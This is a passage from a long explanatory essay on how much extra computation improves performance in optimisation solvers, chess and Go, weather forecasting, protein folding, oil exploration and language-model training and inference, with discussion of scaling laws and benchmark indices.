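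Hardware plays a much smaller role when progress is measured by the number of problems solved. One day on a computer from 2001 equals about 72 minutes on the modern one. Faster hardware therefore brought within a one-day limit only the problems that took the old solvers between 72 minutes and 24 hours on the modern computer. Koch and colleagues report that only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so the total is probably below twenty. The new solvers also finished the 234 problems that the old ones did not, all within six hours, though they used up to eight threads while the old ones mostly used one.

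Extra time let the old solvers finish those 14 problems, raising their total from 91 to 105 over 3.6 doublings. That is a gain of about 10 log-odds points per doubling, or less if some of the 14 were linear programs. SCIP gained six to eight times as much on its own test. Selection again explains part of the difference. Koch and colleagues explain in a talk on the study that the newest problems in the comparison come from a collection limited to problems that at least one modern solver could finish within four hours. Many of them were far beyond the abilities of solvers in 2001.

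Speed did so little for the old solvers because the hardest problems had far too many branches. Most of the new methods reduce the number of branches a solver has to examine, as the cut did for the lorry. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 nodes and took 32 hours on a Pentium III, while the new one needed a single node and less than three seconds on the modern computer.

Current solvers also differ widely. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* gives results from November 2025 on 240 problems, with eight threads per solver. COPT, a commercial program, solved 91% and SCIP 55%, a gap of about 370 log-odds points. Even at the 60 to 80 points per doubling from its own test, SCIP would need a computer at least 25 times as fast to catch up. The best commercial solvers may be further ahead, because several have left these tests. Gurobi, for example, withdrew in 2024, according to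 Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

Someone in 2001 who knew exactly how fast computers would become, and how much the solvers of the day gained from speed, would have expected fewer than twenty additional solved problems. Software progress would also have been hard to extrapolate. Grace found that SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions from 2007 to 2011 took 19% less time each year on similar hardware, which means speed doubled about every three years. But progress on individual problems often came in jumps. A 1994 solver took 311 seconds on one circuit problem, and Grasp took 0.02 seconds two years later. Another problem, c6288, was not solved by any solver in the same comparison, the newest of which was from 2008.

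## Weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, calculates how each cell will change over the next few minutes using the equations of air flow and heat, and repeats this until it reaches the time being forecast. Faster computers allow smaller cells. The model doesn't choose between moves, so the argument from game trees does not apply to it. If extra computation still brought the same steady gain as in chess, the relation would be about computing in general, not only search.

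Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for such a relation between computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion have since relied on their results. Protein-folding programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and compute a picture of the rock from the echoes before deciding where to drill.

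### One line for each field

For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line,

performance = a + b × log10(C)

where C is computing power and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. A straight line of this kind means logarithmic returns, whereas economists usually assume a power law, in which ten times the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling |
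|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 73 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 74 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error 0.33°F smaller | 0.10°F |
| Protein structure, score out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 2.0 |
| BP's drilling success rate | 33 | 43 percentage points | 13 |

Computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field. In chess, it explains 88%. The gains in chess and Go are almost equal, just above the 50-to-70 range.

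Only those two share a unit. One can put the drilling result on the same scale, since each well either finds oil or does not. A rise from 28.5% to 71.5% equals 96 log-odds points per doubling, but that figure depends on the starting success rate. The line also cannot continue for long, because a company that began with a success rate of 20% would find oil with every well after a little over six doublings. The temperature line has a limit too, because an average error cannot fall below zero. In both fields, the curve must eventually flatten, so a straight line can describe only part of it.

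### What the builders of Deep Blue expected

The chess figure is close to the one the Deep Blue team used for planning. Thompson and colleagues quote C. J. Tan, who managed the project at IBM, as expecting 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, recall that in 1976 the program Chess 4.5 played more than one class (200 points) better on a supercomputer than on its regular machine, which was ten times slower.

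Hsu and colleagues also estimated how fast a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, examined 700,000 positions per second and was rated about 350 points below him. They added 200 points to the gap because Kasparov had studied its games. Searching three plies deeper would roughly close the 550-point gap, and each ply requires a sixfold increase in speed, so they needed a machine about 216 times as fast, or 150 million positions per second. That is a gain of 71 points per doubling of speed. At Tan's figure of 60 points, the machine would have needed to examine about 400 million positions per second, so a small difference in the assumed gain more than doubles the required speed.

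Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. The forecast that 150 million would be required was very good, but the team had changed more than the speed. Before the match, Tan said in Discover magazine's *deeper blue* that raw speed was not enough and that the team was concentrating on chess knowledge. A history of the match by the American Physical Society calls faster processors the biggest improvement of that year but also credits a grandmaster's work on the machine's knowledge. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists the chess chip, the parallel design, the search extensions and the evaluation function among the reasons for the victory.

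The intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, searched 3 to 5 million positions per second and was about 200 points weaker than Kasparov, so it had gained about 150 points on him in two to three doublings of speed. That is 53 to 71 points per doubling, almost exactly the popular rule. But Deep Thought 2 also had completely new software and processors with more chess knowledge, so faster hardware alone must have added less.

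### When hardware and software improve together

All five regressions have the same problem. The logarithm of computing power rose almost in a straight line over time, so a regression on computing power was nearly a regression on the calendar year. It cannot separate the effect of computing power from the effect of another cause that also grew steadily.

Suppose that faster hardware adds exactly 25 points a year to chess ratings, that better software adds another 25, and that computers become ten times faster every five years. The regression would then show a gain of 250 points per tenfold increase and explain 100% of the variation, although hardware had contributed only 125 of those points. In general,

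fitted gain = h + s / g

where h is the true gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, s is the number of points that software adds each year, and g is the number of tenfold increases per year. In the example, s / g is 25 / 0.2, or 125.

These invented numbers are close to Grace's estimates for chess. The unexplained 12% in chess measures only how far the ratings strayed from the line. It doesn't measure the contribution of everything except computing power, because steady progress in software doesn't affect it. Controlled tests with old engines suggest that software accounts for about half of the improvement. If so, computing power accounts for only about 120 of the 242 points, or 36 points per doubling of computing power.

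Thompson and colleagues also ran a version of the regression that is less exposed to this problem. It uses changes from one observation to the next instead of levels, so it shows an effect of computing power only if ratings rose most when computing power did. The estimated chess gain then falls from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 28 per doubling. This may be too low, because any error in a machine's estimated speed is large compared with a single year's change, and such errors push the result towards zero. The true average probably lies between 93 and 242 points per tenfold increase.

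The temperature forecasts come from the US Weather Prediction Center, whose *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* go back to 1972, and the methods behind them also changed over time. Until 1995 the center's forecasters relied mainly on the Klein-Lewis method, which predicted how far temperatures would depart from normal. In 1983 they gained a second set of equations, with a correction for recent errors, and in the 1990s they began to use MOS, which corrects the output of a physical model using statistics of its past performance. Such corrections take very little computation, but the regression attributes any benefit from them to the supercomputers.

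A better comparison holds the software fixed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) once produced forecasts for several decades of past weather with a single version of its software, so these forecasts could improve over the years only because there were more observations. In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) used these forecasts and a simple model of how errors grow to study the improvement in ECMWF's regular forecasts. They found that most of it came from changes to the weather model. Better starting conditions made a large contribution around 2000, and additional observations mattered less, at least for the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

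Even this does not isolate computing power, because changes to the model include better physics that comes from research, as well as a finer grid that needs more computation. Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026) describes improvements to the physics in ECMWF's physical model, including a new treatment of sea ice and a more realistic account of heavy showers.

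Oil exploration has more rival causes. BP's success rate depends on the quality of its surveys and on which prospects it chooses to drill, and a company may take fewer risks when the oil price is low. These factors are unrelated to the speed of BP's computers, but any of them could have changed along with it.

It may not be possible to divide the credit exactly between hardware and software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which Thompson also co-wrote, compared two designs of language model, the older LSTM and the newer Transformer. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The better software helped more on a larger computer, as it did with the SAT solver MapleSat19.

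*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this undermines the usual way of measuring software progress, which is to credit software with any improvement that computing power does not explain. In the paper's extreme example, better algorithms raise performance only up to a limit set by computing power. If computers then stopped improving, progress from algorithms would soon stop too.

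This partly defends the original regression. If programmers found many of their best methods because they had faster computers to run them on, then 242 points may be closer to how much progress computer chess would lose if hardware stopped improving. It is still the wrong figure for how much one program gains from a faster computer, which is what Levy and Newborn's rule is about.

### What the experiments establish

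Thompson and colleagues answer the objection that correlation does not prove causation by arguing that experiments in each field have shown that more computation improves results.

The evidence is convincing about the direction of the effect, which is that more computation improves results. In chess, it comes from matches between copies of one program given different amounts of computation. For weather, *WeatherBench* (2020) reports that ECMWF's physical model used much less computation and was less accurate when run with grid cells about 310 and 210 km wide instead of 10 km.

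Halving the width of a weather model's grid cells takes eight times as much computation, because the model needs four times as many cells to cover the globe and has to take time steps half as long. Doubling the computing power therefore makes the cells only about a fifth narrower.

Returns from better starting conditions should also be roughly logarithmic, because small errors in those conditions grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, halving the initial errors keeps a forecast equally accurate for two days longer, and halving them again adds only another two days. But more computation removes only some of these errors, and it cannot make up for missing observations.

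The experiments give much weaker support for the size of the gains. Thompson and colleagues include one with Rosetta, a program that assembles possible protein shapes from fragments of known ones and keeps those with the lowest calculated energy. This is quite similar to the search in a chess program. Extra computation improved Rosetta's results by 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. Even if a single doubling produced that gain, a tenfold increase would add only 1 to 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 in the regression. So computation helps Rosetta, but most of the progress in the regression probably came from something else.

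### Weather models that learn from past weather

Since the early 2020s, trained weather models have produced better forecasts on much smaller computers, although according to the regression better forecasts require much bigger ones. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such a model is a neural network trained on records of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It makes a forecast without solving the physical equations, by predicting one step ahead and then using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

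Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, collects the main results. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's leading physical model, on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the physical model needed about an hour on 11,664 processor cores around 2020, according to *WeatherBench*. In 2024 DeepMind's GenCast was more accurate than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. An ensemble is a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points that shows how uncertain the outlook is. GenCast took eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast.

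Public forecasting services soon adopted the method. ECMWF began running its own trained model, AIFS, alongside its physical one in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS improves forecasts by up to 20%, including those of tropical cyclone tracks, and uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with AIGFS, which uses 0.3% of the computation of its physical model, according to Lee.

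If energy is a fair guide to computation, the fitted line implies that a thousandfold reduction in energy should have increased the error in a three-day temperature forecast by about 1°F. Instead, *AIFS* (2024) reports substantially lower errors than the physical model from the second day onwards.

Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. The ensemble version of AIFS uses 31 km cells and the physical ensemble uses 9 km cells, according to the Belgian weather service's site meteo.be. If computation grows eightfold each time the cell width halves, a physical model at 31 km would need about 40 times less computation than one at 9 km, which leaves a factor of about 25 for the new method. However, a coarser grid normally makes a physical forecast worse, so it cannot explain why the trained forecasts are better.

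Measuring only the computation per forecast also leaves out a great deal of computation done beforehand. AIFS and GraphCast both learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by combining decades of observations with a physical model. Running that model and training the networks both took computation, but as with the Hex players, this work is done once and reduces the computation needed for every later forecast. The trained models also still rely on a physical system to prepare their starting conditions each day, as ECMWF notes for the ensemble version. Future models may not need this step. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations.

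The size of the trained models' lead depends on the measure. Lang and Magnusson point out that the first of these models tended to produce forecasts that were too smooth. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns and nobody can tell which. Forecasting moderate wind in both towns gives a smaller average squared error than forecasting a storm in one of them and being wrong half the time, even though neither town will have moderate wind. A model trained to minimise average error therefore learns to produce these in-between forecasts.

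Trained models also have trouble with record-breaking weather. Geekweek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań* reports that Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected record events from 2018 to 2020 and compared forecasts from HRES with those from GraphCast and other trained models. The trained models did well in ordinary conditions but worse than HRES on the records, and their accuracy fell as the extremes grew larger. They underestimated the severity of record heat and cold and predicted such events too rarely, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events*. The physical equations in HRES hold at any temperature, while the trained models learned from past data with no examples beyond the old records.

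Trained models have kept improving on other measures. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the US physical model. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) takes these figures from a preliminary analysis of 13 storms. The analysis did not include ECMWF's physical model, which is usually more accurate than the US one. For ocean waves, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports errors about 10% below those of the physical system, which is equivalent to forecasting about one day further ahead with the same accuracy.

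It is too early to fit a new trend line to the trained models. RTTNews' *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that Google's latest model is 2.4 times larger than its predecessor and that its rainfall forecasts are 60% better. But the new model also uses hourly satellite observations and produces more detailed forecasts, so plotting accuracy against size would again attribute the effects of several changes to size alone.

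### AlphaFold 2 and a line through five points

Researchers in protein folding test their programs every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published, and score each prediction out of 100. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. It uses a neural network, trained on the public archive of known structures, to predict the positions of the atoms directly, whereas Rosetta assembles and tests thousands of candidate shapes.

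Five observations are very few for a regression. Even if computing power had nothing to do with the scores, chance alone would produce a line that explains more than 77% of the variation about once in twenty tries. A misleading fit is even more likely when both quantities rise over time. One unusual program can also determine most of the slope. Including AlphaFold 2 in the regression attributes the gains from its new design to computing power, while a regression on only the earlier programs would not have predicted those gains.

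In the hardest category, the best typical score rose from just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, to AlphaFold 2's 87 in 2020. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computation, that gain would have required about four tenfold increases, or ten thousand times the computation, in two years. DeepMind used more computation for the second version, but the new design is a far more plausible explanation for most of the gain. A forecaster who used this rate and expected computing power to grow tenfold every five years would have predicted AlphaFold 2's score for about 2038.

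## Language models: doubling the computation spent on training

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the network's constants, called parameters, to make the right tokens more likely. By the time anyone asks the model a question, its parameters already contain whatever helps with prediction, including facts, grammar and ways of solving problems.

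Doubling a language model's training compute therefore improves the knowledge and skill it applies to every question, without adding computation for any particular question. Doubling the speed of the chess computer Belle would instead have let it search further ahead from the position on the board, using the same chess knowledge. The closest case to language model training so far is Hex, where doubling the training compute added about 150 Elo points.

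The computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it are partly linked. When developers increase training computation, they usually use part of the increase to train a larger network, which then needs more computation for every token it produces.

### What one doubling does to prediction error

The best-known scaling law for language models comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

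L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error. For each token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the constants A and α set how large that error is and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the extra error from the limited amount of text, and B and β set its size and how quickly it shrinks as the text grows.

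Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Hoffmann's team tested its law by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens for each parameter, or 1.4 trillion in total. With the new constants, the loss is

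L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the best way to use a doubling is to increase both by a factor of about 1.4. The two terms that depend on N and D then shrink by about 12%.

| Doublings of Chinchilla's training compute | Loss | Fall from the last doubling | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.974 | | 13.9% |
| 1 | 1.956 | 0.018 | 14.1% |
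| 5 | 1.902 | 0.011 | 14.9% |
| 10 | 1.863 | 0.006 | 15.5% |

The last column is the geometric average of the probabilities, which cannot rise above 16.2% on this curve. Each doubling produces a reduction in loss about 12% smaller than the one before, so the returns measured by loss are not logarithmic. John Stanback guessed that in chess each doubling adds 10% less than the last, which gives nearly the same curve.

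It is uncertain how much further the loss can fall. Hoffmann's team published a lower value for the floor, E, of 1.69, and with their constants Chinchilla's loss could still fall by 0.23 instead of 0.16. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding in the published constants. The original paper gave margins of error so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. Even in the corrected fit, E has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the reduction in loss from doubling the computation.

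### From prediction error to correct answers

A drop in loss from 1.974 to 1.956 is weak evidence about whether the model can now solve a particular equation, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and most tokens have nothing to do with equations.

The way a test is scored can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps and the answer counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Early in training, a model can get much better at single steps while its score stays near zero.

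At the other end, the score has to level off as it approaches 100%, or sooner if some of the answers in the test are wrong. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, therefore tend to produce S-shaped curves, with a steep middle and flat ends. On multiple-choice tests the curve starts higher, since a model that guesses among four options gets 25%.

Researchers disagree about how much of the jump comes from the scoring. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that some earlier studies attributed sudden new abilities to all-or-nothing scoring, while others found real breaks once the loss fell below a certain level. In either case, a forecaster who had seen only the first flat stretch would have trouble predicting the jump.

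### Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, tried to predict scores directly from training compute. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the success rate, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. A and α here are new constants that differ between benchmarks.

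If we convert this formula into log-odds points and use an invented α of 0.2, doubling training compute adds 59 points for a model with a success rate of 10%, 33 points at 50%, and 25 points at 90%. At very high success rates, the gain settles at about 120 × α, the same expression that Neumann and Gros use for games. So if the formula is right, the log-odds gain from each doubling on a single benchmark shrinks at first and then becomes almost constant.

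To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to their smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute, or 2.7 doublings. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average over twelve benchmarks. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school maths test GSM8K. Near a success rate of 50%, that is about 39 log-odds points, over half the gain from a doubling under the chess rule.

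The test was also easier than a real forecast because the team left out results less than 5 percentage points above guessing, which they considered too noisy. The method therefore works only once small models have begun to succeed. The choice of formula isn't settled either, since the more flexible curve from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* had a slightly larger average error but came closer on six of the twelve benchmarks.

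*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can fit every task, because performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others still. It instead uses a neural network trained on the progress of many earlier training runs. On 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

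Comparing different developers' models is harder, because models with similar training compute can score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the score attainable with a given amount of training compute after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. This helps a developer set a target, but it does not show how much the next doubling of compute will improve a particular model's score.

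### Ratings from people's preferences

The closest equivalent to a chess rating comes from asking people to compare models' answers. On the Arena leaderboard, one of the measures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A formula like Elo's turns the votes into ratings, so a 70-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 60% of the time.

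Easy questions shrink such a lead, as they do with success rates. A model that wins 70% of the votes on hard questions leads by 147 points on those questions, but its overall lead is only 70 points if half of all questions are so easy that voters choose at random. Voters may also reward a pleasant style or a confident tone, while a chess game has a definite result.

The gain from each doubling of training compute can't be reliably estimated from these ratings, because the companies behind the leading models seldom disclose how much compute they used. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, for this reason.

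### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is Elo's formula with the benchmark as the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

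ECI scores, like Elo ratings, have an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with slope s, one ECI point equals about 174 × s log-odds points. This is 14 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and 36 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

An estimate of the gain from computation comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method behind the index. They compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of the same generation share their training methods. On average,

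capability = 0.168 × ln(C) + constant

where C is training compute and capability is on an earlier scale with smaller numbers. A doubling adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units, and a tenfold increase adds 0.39. For comparison, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, so a doubling covers about a ninth of that distance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the earlier scale and 20 points apart on the ECI. Doubling training compute therefore adds about 2.8 ECI points, and a tenfold increase adds about 9. The slopes convert these gains into log-odds points.

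| Benchmark | Approximate gain per doubling, in log-odds points |
|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning) | 20 |
| WeirdML | 40 |
| ARC-AGI | 100 |

This range is wide enough to include the chess rule of fifty to seventy points and many other rules. The same improvement in capability produces five times as many log-odds points on some tests as on others, because tests differ in how much their questions vary in difficulty. The last two rows also combine two versions of the index and apply the Llama results to tests far too hard for the smaller Llama models.

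It is even less clear whether the gain stays constant. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 0.14 units per doubling for Llama 2 but only 0.08 for the more capable Llama 3.1. They don't know why the figures differ and are more suspicious of the second, though a gain that shrinks at higher levels of capability would produce the same pattern.

Scores in Epoch AI's earlier version of the index show the same difference. Llama 2's score rose from 98.4 to 116.8 between the versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1's rose from 115.6 to 128.1 between 8 billion and 405 billion. If all models in a generation learned from the same amount of text, these are gains of 5.5 and 2.2 ECI points per doubling of training computation. But the gains from one size to the next are uneven. Llama 2 gained 0.9 points between 13 billion and 34 billion parameters, then 10.6 between 34 billion and 70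 billion. With so few models in each generation, we cannot tell whether the scores follow a straight line or a curve as computation doubles.

A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a test that involves images. A high rank on the index also does not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

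### How much comes from better methods

Fitting a line to language models from different years would repeat the mistake of the chess and weather regressions, because training methods improved while computers grew. Researchers measure this improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, by how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to the same performance.

The estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, which found that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Parker Whitfill objected that computation had grown as methods improved in the data, and that correcting for this might reduce the total by a factor of ten, leaving about 2 times a year. The newer study by Ho and colleagues avoids some of this problem by measuring the effect of computation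 within each Llama generation. Its central estimate is 6 times a year, but the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the gain per doubling. If extra computation adds little, as it did for Llama 3.1, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement.

By a rough estimate from the same figures, growth in training computation accounts for about half of the improvement in the best language models, as it probably did in chess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. At 0.12 units per doubling, this growth adds 0.27 units of capability a year, while Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Based on the gains of individual Llama generations, computation's share could be anywhere from 35% to 59%.

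In March 2023, a forecaster who knew GPT-4's capability, the average gain per doubling of training compute and the future growth of that compute would have expected computation alone to add 0.65 units by August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared. GPT-5 was 1.05 units better than GPT-4. With unchanged methods, that improvement would have required about 500 times GPT-4's training compute, or between 200 and 6,000 times if the gain per doubling is taken from Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 instead.

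Even a trend in capability over time, which includes the effect of better methods, can change without warning. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Ho and colleagues found in their own data that the rate of progress almost doubled from April 2024, several months before those models appeared. But their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the date deserves little weight.

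Dividing the credit also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers contradicts. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to Transformers and the better balance between network size and training text that Hoffmann's team had found. The many smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better optimisers, together made training less than ten times as efficient. If that is right, developers with small budgets have gained much less from the past decade of research than the headline figures imply.

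### The falling cost of a given score

The fastest improvement in recent estimates is in cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch article from September, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

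The thirteenfold fall, equivalent to 3.7 halvings a year, is in the price of running a model. Developers can lower that price by spending more on training, so the fall does not mean that training became 13 times more efficient. By the scaling law above, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss if it were trained on 2.6 times as much text. Training would take 30% more computation, but each answer would take half as much. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce the price.

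The rate also depends on the task and on how long models have been able to do it. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths problems. The cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr notes that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be subsidising part of the fall. The full report includes the caveat that developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, a Hindustan Times article that discusses the report, adds that the cost of training the leading models has meanwhile risen about 3.5-fold a year.

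Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower decline. Using over 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, he estimates that the price of a given level of quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. One likely reason for the difference is that Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market, where many customers pay more than they need to. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it shifts the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the estimated decline.

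Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Tokens keep getting cheaper, but reasoning models use so many more of them that the saving disappears.

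## Language models: doubling the computation spent on each answer

A developer can also give a trained language model more computation for each question without changing the model. This is the closest counterpart to running a chess program on a faster computer.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to spend more computation on an answer is to have the model reason for longer. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of working before its answer uses about twice as much computation as one that writes 1,000. The extra working lets the model split a problem into steps, check them and abandon an approach that fails. Many companies offer a "reasoning effort" setting with levels such as low, medium and high.

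A developer can instead have the model attempt the same question many times and take the most common answer. If there is a verifier, a reliable procedure for checking whether an answer is correct, the developer can keep any answer that passes rather than the most common one. For example, a program with a bug often comes with tests that a correct repair must pass.

Tree search applies the same idea to parts of an answer. The model proposes several first steps, a second network scores them, and the program continues only from those with the highest scores. This resembles search in Go, except that there are no rules from which to list every possible step, so the search cannot find the right step if the model never proposes it.

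### What repeated attempts can achieve

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, two attempts give a 2% chance of at least one success, 64 give 47%, 128 give 72% and 256 give 92%. The first doubling roughly doubles the odds, which adds about 120 log-odds points, while the last, from 128 to 256 attempts, adds about 270.

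The score on a whole test improves more slowly, because its problems differ in difficulty. A model that solves a problem on 50% of attempts will probably solve it within a few tries, but if its success rate is 1 in 10,000, it needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of solving it. Each doubling therefore helps mainly with the problems in between. Attempts by the same model are also not fully independent. *Appendix B*, Stanford's notes on a guest lecture, points out that they may repeat the same mistake.

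The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives the correct answer, so it describes real performance only if there is a way to identify that answer. Taking a vote, which selects the most common answer, often fails to do this. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and 45% give the same wrong one, a vote among a thousand attempts is almost always wrong, which is worse than a single attempt. If 40% give the correct answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the vote is almost always right. Once there are enough attempts to establish which answer is most common, more attempts don't change the result.

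### A large gain with a verifier and almost none without

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both cases in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had models attempt each mathematics and programming problem up to 10,000 times, and each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, up to 250 times. The table gives some of their results in log-odds points.

| Test and model | Attempts | Problems solved | Gain per doubling |
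|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1 to 250 | 15.9% to 56% | 42 |
| CodeContests (programming), Gemma-2B | 1 to 10,000 | 0.02% to 7.1% | 78 |
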